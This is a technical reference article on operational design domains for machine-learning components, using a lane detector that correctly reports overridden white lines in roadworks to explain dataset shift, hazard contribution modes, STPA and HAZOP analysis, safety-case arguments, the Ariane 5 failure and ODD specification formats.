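# Correct machine-learning outputs used outside the operational design domain

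## What an operational design domain is, and why validation holds only inside it

The operational design domain (ODD) of an automated system is the stated set of conditions, such as weather, place, time of day and speed, in which its developers designed it to work. The idea comes from automated driving and has since spread to aircraft, railways and farm machinery. It is especially important when part of a system learned its behaviour from data, because developers know how such a part behaves mainly from tests, and a test covers only the conditions under which it was run.

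A car's lane detector receives images from a forward-facing camera and returns the positions of the painted lines on either side of the car. Suppose its developers trained it on motorway images in which people had traced the lines by hand. They then tested it on new images, all from dry motorways with permanent white markings, and it placed the lines correctly in 99% of them. Some months later, a driver switches on lane keeping and enters roadworks.

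On German roads, yellow lines guide traffic through roadworks and override the permanent white ones, as the research report *Beanspruchung und Entfernbarkeit temporärer Fahrbahnmarkierung* explains. The white lines may well stay visible, and a lane detector working as trained locates them accurately. The steering software then follows them out of the diverted lane. *GeoDrive-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of driving scenes from different countries, includes a similar work zone, with cones among old lane markings, where the expected response is to follow the temporary markings. The Minnesota Department of Transportation commissioned a study of how lane-assistance systems cope with temporary, removed or masked markings, which SRF Consulting describes in *Lane-Keeping System Evaluation in MnDOT Work Zones*.

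The detector and the code that prepares its images and processes its output form a machine-learning (ML) component, which is a part of a larger system and gets its behaviour from data. The larger system also includes the camera, the path-planning software, the steering and the driver. In an automated vehicle, data can pass through many components before it reaches the planner. One architecture in the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) has eight separate vision components, which feed modules that combine sensor data and locate the vehicle.

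A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm. In the roadworks, the hazard is a car steering along a line that leads out of the open lane, even if the driver takes the wheel in time to avoid a collision. Using a correct output outside the operational design domain is one of several hazard contribution modes, the ways a component's output, accurate or not, can help cause a hazard.

Safety engineers distinguish verification, which checks that a component meets its specification, from validation, which checks that it is fit for its purpose. Nobody can write down what a lane line looks like in pixels, so an ML component is hard to specify. The National Academies point out that training examples take the place of a written functional specification, and that this specification is always incomplete because no one can collect every possible input. Developers therefore assume that an input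 between training examples should get an answer between theirs. This assumption of smoothness doesn't help when the training set has no examples for an input to fall between, which may be the case for a white line with a yellow one painted across it.

### The definition and its spread

Most engineers start from the definition in SAE International's *J3016* (2021), which sets out the six levels of driving automation. It defines the ODD as the "operating conditions under which a given driving automation system or feature thereof" is designed to work. These conditions can include, among other things, limits on environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of particular traffic or road features. The first version used "driving mode" instead, a term that SAE International now rejects as imprecise. The International Organization for Standardization co-published a technically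 equivalent text, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, in 2021.

One example in J3016 is close to the lane detector. It is a feature for slow traffic on access-controlled freeways, in fair weather, with good lane markings and no construction. A feature has only one ODD, which may include many variables, and it operates as designed only when every variable meets its criterion. If the lane markings don't meet theirs, the feature is outside its ODD even on a dry road in good light.

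The point at which a vehicle leaves the domain is less clear. In another of the examples, a highway feature that needs clearly visible lane lines meets a short stretch where something obscures them. It continues by using other cues, such as a digital map or the vehicle ahead, and prompts the driver to take over only when a later gap in visible lines lasts longer. SAE International therefore does not count every temporary change as an "ODD exit". A stricter usage is more suitable for determining what a test covers. Under that usage, a vehicle exits the domain when actual conditions stop satisfying the ODD, whether or not the vehicle can cope.

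J3016 defines terms and imposes no requirements. The manufacturer sets the limits of the ODD, and may do so for commercial as well as technical reasons.

In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) extends the definition to any AI-based system and, by extension, to each of its AI or ML constituents, according to *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026). An ODD can therefore cover a single component. An ODD for the whole car lists roads and weather, whereas one for the lane detector alone may need limits on image brightness or contrast. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a railway paper that builds on a 2025 German rail specification, gives limits of this kind. Experts accepted images of a part with rotations between −30° and +30° and displacements of up to 5 millimetres. For farm machinery, *Toward an Agricultural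 Operational Design Domain* (2025) nests smaller domains, one for each machine process, inside a larger one.

Ideally, engineers begin with the operational domain (OD), the conditions they expect the whole product to encounter, and derive the ODD of each part from it. A car designed for motorways will eventually encounter roadworks. If the detector's ODD excludes roadworks, another part of the car or the driver has to handle them.

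### Why a test result depends on the conditions sampled

Suppose the lane detector misplaces the lines in 1% of images in clear weather and in 20% of images in heavy rain. Its overall error then depends on the share of driving, *w*, that takes place in heavy rain:

overall error = (1 − *w*) × 1% + *w* × 20%

Suppose a detector's error rate is 20% in heavy rain and 1% otherwise. If 2% of driving is in heavy rain, the overall error rate is 0.98% + 0.40% = 1.38%. If 30% of driving is in heavy rain, the same detector's overall error rate is 0.70% + 6.00% = 6.70%, nearly five times as high.

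Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives a parallel example of a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester whose 1,000 images include 900 cats measures an accuracy of 94%, while a colleague with 900 dogs measures 86%. Both calculate correctly, but at the actual ratio in Germany, about three dogs to four cats, accuracy is 90.7%. Wiesbrock proposes attaching probabilities to the conditions in the ODD, so that testers can sample each kind of case as often as it occurs in use, or reweight existing results.

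Reweighting cannot supply the lane detector's error rate in heavy rain, because it requires an error rate for each condition as an input. The developers tested only on dry roads, so *w* was zero and they measured an error rate of 1%. The rate in heavy rain could be 2% or 90%, and the test result would be the same. Even if 2% of a 1,000-image test set came from heavy rain, that would be only 20 images. An error rate of 20% would produce about four mistakes among them, too few to estimate the rate precisely.

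In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) treat every safety claim as conditional on the ODD, and warn against assuming that the guarantees still hold once a system is outside it. The lane detector may work well or badly on a damp road that its developers never tested, and the test result gives no grounds for expecting either. The result has *context validity* only where the conditions of use match those in which the developers gathered it.

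### Three forms of dataset shift

Statisticians describe the same problem in terms of data. Dataset shift is a difference between the joint distribution P(*x*, *y*) in the data used to develop a model and the distribution in the data it receives in use, where *x* is an input, here a camera image, and *y* is the right answer, here the position and type of the lane lines. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) credits the foundational treatment to Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues (2009) and the division into three forms to Moreno-Torres and colleagues (2012). In *dashi*, a paper on software for detecting shifts in health data, Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2026) define each form by the part of the distribution that changes.

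In *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs, P(*x*), changes, but the right answer for any given input, P(*y*|*x*), stays the same. Heavy rain alters the lane detector's images with spray and glare, but a person would still trace the lane lines in the same place. The increase from 2% to 30% rain in the arithmetic above is therefore a covariate shift.

In *prior shift*, the frequency of each answer, P(*y*), changes, while the inputs that go with each answer, P(*x*|*y*), look the same. Suppose the detector also reports when a lane is about to end. Lanes end more often on a motorway with many junctions, though each ending looks like those in the training images. The detector's error rate can still rise, because learning methods tend to keep the overall error low by accepting more mistakes on rare cases, as the National Academies explain, and those mistakes become more frequent when the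 cases become common.

In *concept shift*, P(*y*|*x*) changes but P(*x*) does not, so the right answer for the same input changes. For example, a camera image cropped to show only a white line looks the same on an open motorway and in roadworks, but the line marks the edge of the lane only on the open motorway. Real roadworks combine concept shift with a change in P(*x*), because cones and yellow paint also change the full image.

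The vocabulary is not quite settled. Fernández-Narro and colleagues use "label shift" as another name for prior shift, while Hodge and colleagues illustrate label shift with the arrival of a new class, which for the lane detector might be temporary yellow lines. The component may give no sign of trouble when such a shift occurs. Fernández-Narro and colleagues use the phrase "silent failures" for clinical systems that keep producing predictions without warning after their statistical assumptions no longer hold.

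Dataset shift can also happen while a system stays inside its ODD. If a car's ODD permits heavy rain, a wet winter can raise the share of driving done in rain from 2% to 30% without any car leaving the ODD.

### Four sets that are easy to confuse

"Outside the ODD", "unlike the training data" and "wrong" describe separate properties, though writers on this subject often use them interchangeably. None of these properties determines where people will use the product.

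| Set | What decides membership | For the lane detector |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions inside the ODD | The developers' statement of permitted conditions | Dry motorways with permanent white markings |
| Inputs like the training data | The images the developers collected | Any image that resembles those, wherever the camera took it |
| Inputs the model gets right (the model scope) | The trained model's answers, compared with the truth | Any image in which it places the lines correctly, including some in rain |
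| Conditions met in use | Where and when people drive | Motorways in all weathers, with roadworks |

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, separate the first three, partly because engineers build a different kind of runtime monitor for each. Their example, a model that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft, shows how much the training data can differ from the ODD. Only 7,868 of the 12,212 synthetic training images in a public dataset, about 64%, fell within the range of approach positions and angles in their ODD. They discarded the rest before training.

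An input can be well inside the ODD and still be *out-of-distribution* (OOD), meaning unlike the training data. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) treats "in-ODD" and "in-distribution" as separate requirements on a component's inputs. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign detector for European cars. Its ODD excludes Chinese signs but includes rare European ones, which may appear in too few training images for the model to learn them. The model may also fail to learn a sign because of how its developers tuned the training.

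The model scope matches neither boundary. A model gets some OOD inputs right and some familiar ones wrong, and two models with the same ODD will have different scopes. Dario and colleagues concede that this scope is theoretical, since determining it would require the true answer for every possible input.

Owners and operators determine the last set. Hodge and colleagues mention a car designed for American roads but imported to the United Kingdom, where the vehicles, weather and road layout differ from what its designers expected. Importing the car doesn't change its ODD, training data or model.

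The hazard arises when a component operates outside the ODD but its output is still correct by the component's own standard. The input may look familiar, as the white line does. Dario and colleagues accept that a model can work correctly outside its ODD, but they leave such cases out of their diagram because inputs from outside the ODD should never reach the model. That is a sound design rule, but drivers still take cars outside the ODD. When a driver follows the motorway into roadworks, the planner receives an accurate reading of the white lines with nothing to indicate that the car has left the ODD.

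Whether the output in the roadworks is correct "by the component's own standard" depends on which standard the developers set. If the detector is meant to report where the permanent lines lie, the output is correct. If it is meant to report the lane the car must follow, the same output is an error, and concept shift explains it. Developers who score a detector against hand-traced white lines have adopted the first standard, perhaps without noticing that they made a choice.

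In a closely related case, the detector's output is plainly wrong in heavy rain, even though the detector still performs on dry roads as its developers measured. Experiments that count errors mostly study cases like this one. They are also relevant to the roadworks case, because in both cases the developers have no evidence about the conditions in which the car is driving.

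## Hazard analysis: how an accurate output can contribute to a hazard

Engineers usually begin a hazard analysis by listing what can break. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), they list the ways each part can fail and work out how each failure would affect the whole system. An FMEA of the lane detector would have one row for a missed line and another for a line reported in the wrong place, but none for a white line reported exactly where it lies, because that isn't a failure.

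McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, link this focus on failure to an implicit assumption that a system working as intended is safe. Safety engineering began around 1950 with spaceflight and weapons, and early engineers worried about structures giving way and chemical processes overheating. As machines took over more decisions, engineers began to examine the "safety of the intended function" separately. That work is most explicit in the car industry, which McDermid and colleagues suspect had overlooked the issue.

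### Four hazard contribution modes

*Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Denney and Pai, 2020) includes accurate outputs among the possible contributors to a hazard. The paper sorts a component's outputs by two properties.

Performance is *expected* when, on inputs that the system requirements cover, the component does at least as well in operation as it did in validation. It is *unexpected* when nobody anticipated the output, or its effect on the system, and nobody saw it during validation. An output is *accurate* when it lies within set bounds of a reference value. In supervised learning, where people label the training examples, the reference is the true answer. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from a numerical reward, it is the action that earns the most reward. Any other output is *with error*. Combining the two properties gives four modes,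 each with an example from the paper:

| | Accurate output | Output with error |
|---|---|---|
| **Expected** | A lane detector measures the distance to markings that a road crew has removed | Sensor errors make the lane lines seem farther away than they are |
| **Unexpected** | An unmanned aircraft banks left where the rules of the air require right | A detector misses a pedestrian in dark clothes against a dark background |

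An output belongs to a hazard contribution mode only if it can take the system into a hazardous state. The scheme therefore excludes some failures, such as a lane detector that stops working while the car is parked. It also includes some accurate outputs, so Smith and colleagues recommend using the modes alongside FMEA.

### True value, requirement and safety threshold

Smith and colleagues judge an output against three standards. The first is the true or optimal value, with bounds on how far an accurate output may differ from it. The second is the requirement, which may allow a larger error. The third is the safety threshold, beyond which the output can make the system hazardous.

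Suppose the lane detector reports the distance to the line on the car's right, and a concrete barrier stands just beyond that line. The true distance is 50 cm. The developers call a report accurate if it is within 5 cm of the truth, and the requirement allows 15 cm. The lane is narrow, so an overestimate of more than 3 cm brings the car too close to the barrier. An underestimate moves the car away from the barrier, where there is room. With these invented numbers, five reports give the same five combinations that Smith and colleagues draw in their diagram:

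| Reported distance | Error | Accurate? | Meets the requirement? | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 cm | −10 cm | No | Yes | Yes |
| 51 cm | +1 cm | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 54 cm | +4 cm | Yes | Yes | No |
| 60 cm | +10 cm | No | Yes | No |
| 70 cm | +20 cm | No | No | No |

The report of 54 cm is accurate and meets the requirement, yet it is unsafe. This can happen because developers choose the accuracy bounds and the requirement based on the component, while the safety threshold comes from the behaviour of the whole car. Engineers then have to work out how much of the permitted error to allocate to the detector. Smith and colleagues do not describe the method for doing so in their paper. A requirement derived from the threshold would have ruled out an overestimate of 4 cm.

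The roadworks case doesn't fit this picture well. The detector may report the distance to the white line without error while the car still leaves the open lane. Tightening the tolerance from 5 cm to 1 cm would not help, because the detector is measuring the distance to the wrong line. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their diagram is a simplification and that a single range of acceptable error may not be enough to express a safety threshold.

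### Removed lane markings and a left turn

In a lane-keeping example from Smith and colleagues, a perception component classifies and locates lanes and estimates the distance to their edges. Its developers did not consider temporary or removed markings when assembling the training data. On a road where a crew has removed the old lines but left visible traces, the component locates the traces correctly and measures the distance to them accurately. The car steers by them and drifts into a neighbouring lane. According to Smith and colleagues, this mode can arise when the safety analysis has already identified a dangerous condition, but developers leave it out of the training data, the tests or the training objective.

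In the aircraft example, collision-avoidance software trained by reinforcement learning has learned to bank left, which is a legitimate way to avoid a collision in some situations. Another aircraft, flown by a human pilot, appears head-on at short range. The rules of the air require both aircraft to bank right, so that they pass left side to left side. The pilot banks right and the software banks left, so both aircraft turn towards the same side.

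Unlike the position of a line, a turn has no true value. The left turn is "accurate" only in that it scores highest on the reward its developers wrote. If the reward leaves out the rule about head-on encounters, even a perfect learner can break that rule. Smith and colleagues also mention unbalanced training data and tests that covered too few collision geometries. More data might fix those problems, but it would not add a missing rule to the reward.

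### Three senses of "correct"

When engineers say a component worked correctly, they may mean that its output was *true of the scene*, that its output was *within the requirement*, or that the component behaved *as in validation*, giving similar answers to similar inputs with about the same error rate.

Pai, one of the scheme's three authors, uses a single definition in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, under which a response is correct when it is the required response. He also notes that a model that has stopped learning always gives the same response to the same input. In that limited sense, the model behaves as it did in validation whatever the weather, and it repeats its mistakes as reliably as its right answers. Many wrong outputs therefore also fit the description "the model did what it was trained to do".

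The table applies the three senses to five cases, assuming that the ODD excludes all of them.

| Case | True of the scene? | Within the requirement? | As in validation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector reports white lines that yellow lines override | Yes | Yes, if the task is to find permanent lines; no, if it is to find the open lane | Yes |
| Detector reports traces of removed lines as lane lines | The position is right, the type is wrong | Only if the requirement covers position alone | Unknown, since the tests had no such traces |
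| Detector misplaces lines in heavy rain | No | No | No |
| Aircraft banks left in a head-on encounter | No true value exists | Only if the requirement omits the rules of the air | Yes, if it was the best-scoring action in tests too |
| Detector places lines correctly on a damp road | Yes | Yes | Yes, though nobody tested it there |

The heavy-rain case is clearly an error in all three senses, and the removed markings are partly an error too. The component's task in that example includes classifying lanes, and a scar in the asphalt is no longer a lane line. A detector that reports it as one has measured the distance correctly but misclassified the object, so the example Smith and colleagues use for an accurate output is accurate only in its measurements. Roadworks where the white paint is still in place are a clearer example of an accurate output, because the lines are still there and the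 only change is that traffic no longer has to follow them.

### Where the line between expected and unexpected blurs

The same example is also hard to classify in the other half of the scheme. Smith and colleagues place the removed markings under expected performance, which they define as concerning inputs that the requirements cover. But the example depends on such markings being missing from the training data. Smith and colleagues name dataset shift as a likely reason for *unexpected* performance, and a road full of removed markings is a dataset shift if the developers never collected any. The example could therefore go in either row of their table. They see little conceptual difference between the two modes and assume that the causes overlap.

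One reading preserves the distinction by having the modes classify what people knew. Performance is then expected if the safety analysts had already identified the condition as dangerous, even though nobody told the people collecting data, and unexpected if nobody had thought of the condition. An identical output therefore changes category once an analyst adds "roadworks" to a list of dangerous conditions.

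Whether the performance was expected still matters for choosing a remedy. Smith and colleagues suggest that engineers can largely prevent hazards from expected performance by adding data, adjusting the training objective and testing more widely. Hazards from unexpected performance need more detection and recovery during operation.

A condition that developers exclude on purpose fits neither row well. If the developers deliberately left roadworks out of the lane detector's ODD, they already knew about the condition. Collecting roadworks images would amount to changing the ODD. If the ODD stays the same, the remedy is to stop lane keeping from operating in roadworks.

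Smith and colleagues support the scheme with worked examples but no experiment, so it shows how an accurate output can contribute to a hazard but not how often this happens. They call it a guide to systematic thinking and do not claim that it is complete. They also exclude interactions between components, although they note that a component's contribution to a hazard often depends on these interactions.

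### The objection from system safety

Some safety engineers would say that this omission removes the main part of the problem. In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) argue that accidents can result from unsafe interactions among components that have not failed and satisfy their requirements. In one of their examples, a car-hire company in Washington state had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while its engine was off. When customers took the cars on a ferry, the devices correctly detected that the cars were moving with their engines off and disabled them. Nobody could drive them ashore, and the ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived.

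A more dangerous example involves aircraft software that prevents pilots from using the thrust reversers in the air. The software detects a landing partly from the weight on the wheels and how fast they spin. When one aircraft hydroplaned on a very wet runway, these signs were absent, so the software kept the reversers locked and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway. A slide in Leveson (2019) sums up a similar problem, in which a Boeing 787 could not clear battery smoke from its cabin: "All software requirements were satisfied! The requirements were unsafe".

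System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the method the handbook teaches, therefore starts from the losses that people want to prevent. The analysts identify the system states that can lead to those losses and draw the system as a set of control loops. They then look for *unsafe control actions*, which are commands that lead to a hazard in a particular context, and finally for why a person or machine might issue them. The description of each unsafe control action must include its context. For example, an automatic brake command is useful during landing but dangerous during take-off. Leveson and Thomas note that engineers would never include a command that was always unsafe.

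For the car in the roadworks, an unsafe control action might read: "Lane-keeping software commands steering along the white lines while yellow lines are in force." This description doesn't mention the detector. To explain the command, an analyst would examine the controller's *process model*, its internal picture of the situation. Thomas (2024) gives the example of a spacecraft lander whose computer shuts off the thrusters in mid-air because leg vibration has produced a false touchdown signal. In the roadworks, the detector's signal is accurate, but the planner's picture is still wrong because it treats the white lines as the edges of the open lane. The analyst would conclude that the planner lacks information about the roadworks.

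The textbook chapter *Safety* makes the same point about machine learning in general. A model cannot be unsafe by itself, and harm becomes possible only when its output affects the world. The chapter lists wrong assumptions and operating a system beyond its specified scenario among the reasons why reliable components are not enough for safety.

Smith and colleagues can answer the charge that anyone who analyses components will find only failures. Their modes explicitly include "non-failing outputs that can be hazardous". They define each mode by how the component's output relates to the behaviour of the wider system, and they derive the safety threshold from that system. This doesn't settle the matter of interactions, because whether an accurate output from the lane detector is hazardous depends on how the planner uses it. If another component detected the yellow lines and the planner gave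 them priority, the same report of the same white line would be harmless.

Leveson reports in the handbook that STPA found more causes than the older methods in every comparison, and at lower cost, though she also developed the theory behind it. Qi, Conmy and colleagues, in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, prefer an older technique because they consider it easier to carry out and explain. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, argue that teams building ML products rarely adopt FMEA or STPA, which take a lot of time and depend on experienced specialists. They propose a modified STPA in which language models do part of the work and people oversee the critical steps.

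### Finding the hazard with guide words

The chemical company ICI developed the older technique, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), for its plants in the early 1970s, according to *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018). A team of experts combines each design parameter with a fixed list of guide words to prompt ideas about possible deviations from the design's intention. For example, "temperature" and "more" give a temperature that is too high, while "flow" and "reverse" give a product flowing backwards. The team records the causes, consequences and safeguards for each deviation.

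HAZOP is based on the assumption, stated by Qi and colleagues, that a problem can arise only when something deviates from the design intent. If the intent is to report the positions of white lines, a detector that reports them correctly in roadworks hasn't deviated from it. Typical guide words don't help much. *Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System* (2026) examines the functions of an automated vehicle depot with four of them: loss of function, more than intended, less than intended and intermittent. None of these describes a function that works properly in the wrong circumstances. Qi and colleagues add words for ML components, including "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete" and "perturbed", but these don't cover that case either, because they describe faulty settings, faulty data or an attack.

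Guiochet (2016), in *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML*, offers a way around this by applying the guide words to the *preconditions* of a task. In one of his examples, a robotic walker helps patients stand up, and a precondition is that the robot is in front of the patient. Applying "no" to this precondition describes a case where the patient tries to stand while the robot is out of position, and may fall. The task has nine conditions, which combine with six guide words to give 54 possible deviations to consider.

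The most useful guide word for the lane detector is "as well as". Guiochet interprets it to mean that the system evaluates the condition correctly, but other, unexpected conditions are also true. Using his column headings, a team could fill in the row like this:

| Column | Entry for the lane detector |
|---|---|
| Element | Precondition for lane keeping: white lane markings are visible |
| Guide word | As well as |
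| Deviation | White markings are visible, and so are temporary yellow markings that override them |
| Possible causes | Roadworks; the crew left the white lines in place; the software checks only that white lines are present |
| Consequences | The detector reports the white lines accurately, the planner follows them, and the car leaves the open lane |
| Safeguards | The driver watches the road and can take the wheel |
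| Comments | The detector's output contains no error, so a check on its accuracy would find nothing |
| Actions required | Recognise roadworks by separate means, such as signs, cones or map data, and return control to the driver before the lanes divide |

A team would need to know something about roadworks to write this row. "As well as" prompts people to think of additional conditions but doesn't supply them, and Guiochet accepts that no single technique finds every hazard. McDermid and colleagues suggest asking detailed questions about the place of use to make dataset shift concrete. For a car that moves from France to Germany, they would ask whether the road signs differ, whether identical signs mean the same thing, and whether they are the same size, which affects how far away the car can detect them. Someone who asked similar questions about lane markings would soon find the German rule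 on yellow lines.

The analysts also need to understand the design accurately. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) uses a HAZOP variant for computer-based systems, in which analysts follow the flow of information between components. The paper warns that the analysis loses much of its value if the finished system differs from the design or from the analysts' understanding of it. If the team wrongly believes that the planner already gives yellow lines priority, it will mark the hazard as controlled.

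### The two legs of the safety argument

Once analysts have found a hazard, developers have to show that they have dealt with it. They often do this in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Smith and colleagues provide a template for part of such a case. The template's top claim is that the developers have acceptably managed a particular component's expected-and-accurate mode with respect to a particular hazard. Two lines of argument support this claim.

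In one part of the argument, developers must show, for each of the component's outputs, either that it is not hazardous when accurate or that the system masks it once it crosses the safety threshold. The second option depends on an explicit assumption that the system can detect the crossing.

For the other leg, developers must show that they have mitigated each cause of the mode, for instance by including the known dangerous conditions in the training and validation data, penalising them in the training objective and covering them in tests.

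Both legs are hard to support in the roadworks. An accurate report of the white lines is hazardous there, so the leg about outputs depends on masking. But the reported distance may be an ordinary one, such as 50 cm, and a monitor that checks only the detector's output has no basis for rejecting it. The assumption about detection can hold only if the system has another source of information about the roadworks.

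Whether new training data reduces the hazard depends on how people label it. Suppose the developers add 10,000 images of roadworks, and the labellers trace the white lines in them as before. Training will then make the detector better at finding white lines among cones and yellow paint, but the hazard will remain. The images help only if the developers also change the task so that the labels show the lane drivers should currently follow.

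### Keeping out-of-domain inputs from the component

Another option is to keep such inputs from reaching the component. In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai argues that the processing before an ML component, or more generally the system architecture, must ensure that the component receives only inputs consistent with its ODD and with the distribution its developers considered. He bases this argument on how he derives performance requirements.

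Pai's example is a warning system for aircraft taxiing at an airport, in which an ML component looks for "No Entry" signs. The safety assessment allows it to miss a sign in at most 2 of every 10,000 taxi operations. The component examines 12 images and confirms a sign if it detects one in at least 6 of them, so it misses the sign when 7 or more images fail. If *p* is the chance of a miss in a single image, and the images are independent, then

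probability of missing the sign = Σ (from *i* = 7 to 12) C(12, *i*) × *p*^*i* × (1 − *p*)^(12 − *i*)

where C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* images out of 12. Pai requires *p* to be at most 0.1, which gives a probability of about 0.00005 and satisfies the target. The limit is about 0.124.

If the aircraft taxis in fog that the ODD excludes and *p* rises to 0.4, the same formula gives 0.158, or about one missed sign in six. A fourfold increase in misses per image has made a missed sign roughly 3,000 times as likely. In practice, successive images resemble one another, which breaks the assumption of independence, and Pai uses the formula only to set requirements, not to verify them. The example still shows how strongly a safety figure depends on the conditions for which *p* was estimated.

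However, the formula counts only incorrect responses. Pai assumes that the scene contains no other sign or object that the component could mistake for a "No Entry" sign, and he doesn't consider a genuine sign that no longer applies. An accurate detection of an obsolete sign would not count as a failure in the calculation, just as an accurate report of an overridden white line would not.

Pai presents the architectural requirement as something for designers to consider, and doesn't build or test a mechanism that meets it. Some limits, such as image brightness, are easy to check. Roadworks are harder because software has to interpret the scene to recognise them, which may require another ML component with its own ODD. Pai also believes that failures on disturbed or abnormal inputs come from an inadequate definition of the ODD. If he is right, an inadequate definition would also limit how well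 a filter in front of the component can work.

### A precedent without machine learning: Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into its flight. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to software that had worked well on Ariane 4.

The software was part of the inertial reference system, which measures a rocket's attitude and movement. One of its functions aligned the system before launch and served no purpose afterwards. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight, so that engineers could restart the countdown quickly after a late hold. Ariane 5 didn't need this feature, but the engineers kept it so that the software would stay the same as Ariane 4's.

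Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4. A value related to that velocity became too large for the software to store as a 16-bit number. The specification required the processor to shut down after any such error, and it did. The backup unit ran identical software and had shut down a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then treated diagnostic data from the failed unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

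The supplier had followed its specification, but the project partners had jointly agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of it, and nobody tested the unit against that trajectory. According to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board, a ground test with simulated signals would have exposed the problem.

The Ariane 5 failure is a close precedent only in that the shutdown met the requirement. The data that reached the main computer did not accurately describe the flight, and the software did not behave as it had on Ariane 4. The Board attributed the loss to specification and design errors. Ariane 5 therefore shows how evidence from one set of conditions can mislead engineers in another, but it is a poor example of an accurate output causing harm.

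The Board's remedies carry over better. It recommended that engineers identify every implicit assumption the code makes about the values it will receive, check those assumptions against the restrictions on the equipment's use, and include trajectory data in specifications and tests. It also observed that the inertial reference system's specification did not state the operational limits that followed from the system's design. The Board thought that declaring such limits should be mandatory for every mission-critical device, and here it would have revealed the conflict with the Ariane 5 trajectory.

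## Formal work on specifying the domain

The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board wanted a declaration of limits, which could be a single line for software that stores a velocity in a 16-bit number. A lane detector needs a longer declaration, because its output depends on rain, glare, paint, road layout and perhaps other things its developers haven't thought of. Engineers have standard formats for writing down such limits, and some have begun to derive the limits from recorded data.

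### A table of permitted conditions

ISO 34503:2023 is the international standard for specifying the operational design domain (ODD) of an automated vehicle. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) adapts its format for aircraft. Engineers who use the format first draw up a taxonomy, a tree of attributes that the operating environment can have. The tree has three main branches. Scenery includes everything that stays in place, such as a road or a runway. Environmental elements include the weather and the connection to outside infrastructure. Dynamic elements are the system itself and the other participants, such as traffic.

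The engineers then fill in a table with a value for each attribute and a qualifier, "included" or "excluded". Part of a table for the lane detector might look like this:

| Branch | Attribute | Qualifier | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Road type | Included | Motorway |
| Scenery | Permanent lane markings | Included | White, visible |
| Environmental | Road surface | Included | Dry |
| Environmental | Visibility | Included | 100 m or more |
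| Dynamic | Speed of the car | Included | 0 to 130 km/h |

The system must work under every combination of included conditions. Nobody may operate it under an excluded condition, and a system that is already running must be switched off if such a condition arises.

The format assumes that an attribute missing from the table has no effect on the system, and Werner and colleagues add that developers must validate this assumption. The table above has no row for temporary markings, so it implies that the yellow lines in the roadworks don't affect lane keeping, which is false. Adding a row that excludes temporary markings would correct this.

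Werner and colleagues describe how developers can look for attributes missing from a domain specification. Developers start from a concept of operations, which describes the system from its users' point of view and includes scenarios outside the conditions the system was designed for. They go through the environment layer by layer, consult existing standards and ask specialists. Each new attribute may require a new scenario, and each new scenario may bring up another attribute, so they revise the concept of operations and the domain specification together. A domain counts as complete only when it includes every safety-relevant attribute. Werner and colleagues don't believe that one taxonomy could serve all of aviation, so each project has to establish completeness for itself, which depends on the attributes its experts think of.

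### How the parameters limit one another

When the acceptable value of one parameter depends on another, an ODD has to specify that relation as well as each parameter's range. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* therefore divides an ODD into a taxonomy, which holds the parameters and their ranges, and an ontology, which holds the relations between them. One of its examples is an aircraft's landing speed, which depends on weather and visibility.

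The lane detector's table needs a relation of this kind. It permits a speed of 130 km/h and a visibility of 100 m, and so it permits both at once. Suppose the car takes one second to react and then brakes at 5 metres per second squared. At a speed of *v* metres per second, its stopping distance in metres is

stopping distance = *v* + *v*² / 10

At 130 km/h (36.1 m/s), the car needs 167 m to stop, much more than the 100 m of visibility. To stop within 100 m, it can travel at no more than about 97 km/h. An engineer would keep both ranges in the table and add the condition that visibility must be at least the stopping distance.

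The added condition gives the permitted region a curved edge. Some researchers represent an ODD as a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides and no dents, which can only approximate such a curve. Many relations are also harder to write down than a stopping distance. Nobody has a short formula for how rain, wind and visibility vary together at a particular airport.

### From the product to the component

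The term ODD applies to different levels of a system in aviation and the car industry. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, EASA defines the operational domain (OD) of an AI-based system as the conditions under which the whole system is designed to function as intended. Each ML component, which EASA calls a "constituent", has an ODD that refines the OD. Carmakers follow J3016 and use ODD for a whole vehicle or feature.

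Aircraft makers have long recorded operating conditions for their systems. EASA adds a second level because those records lack details, such as limits on image brightness, that people need when they select training data.

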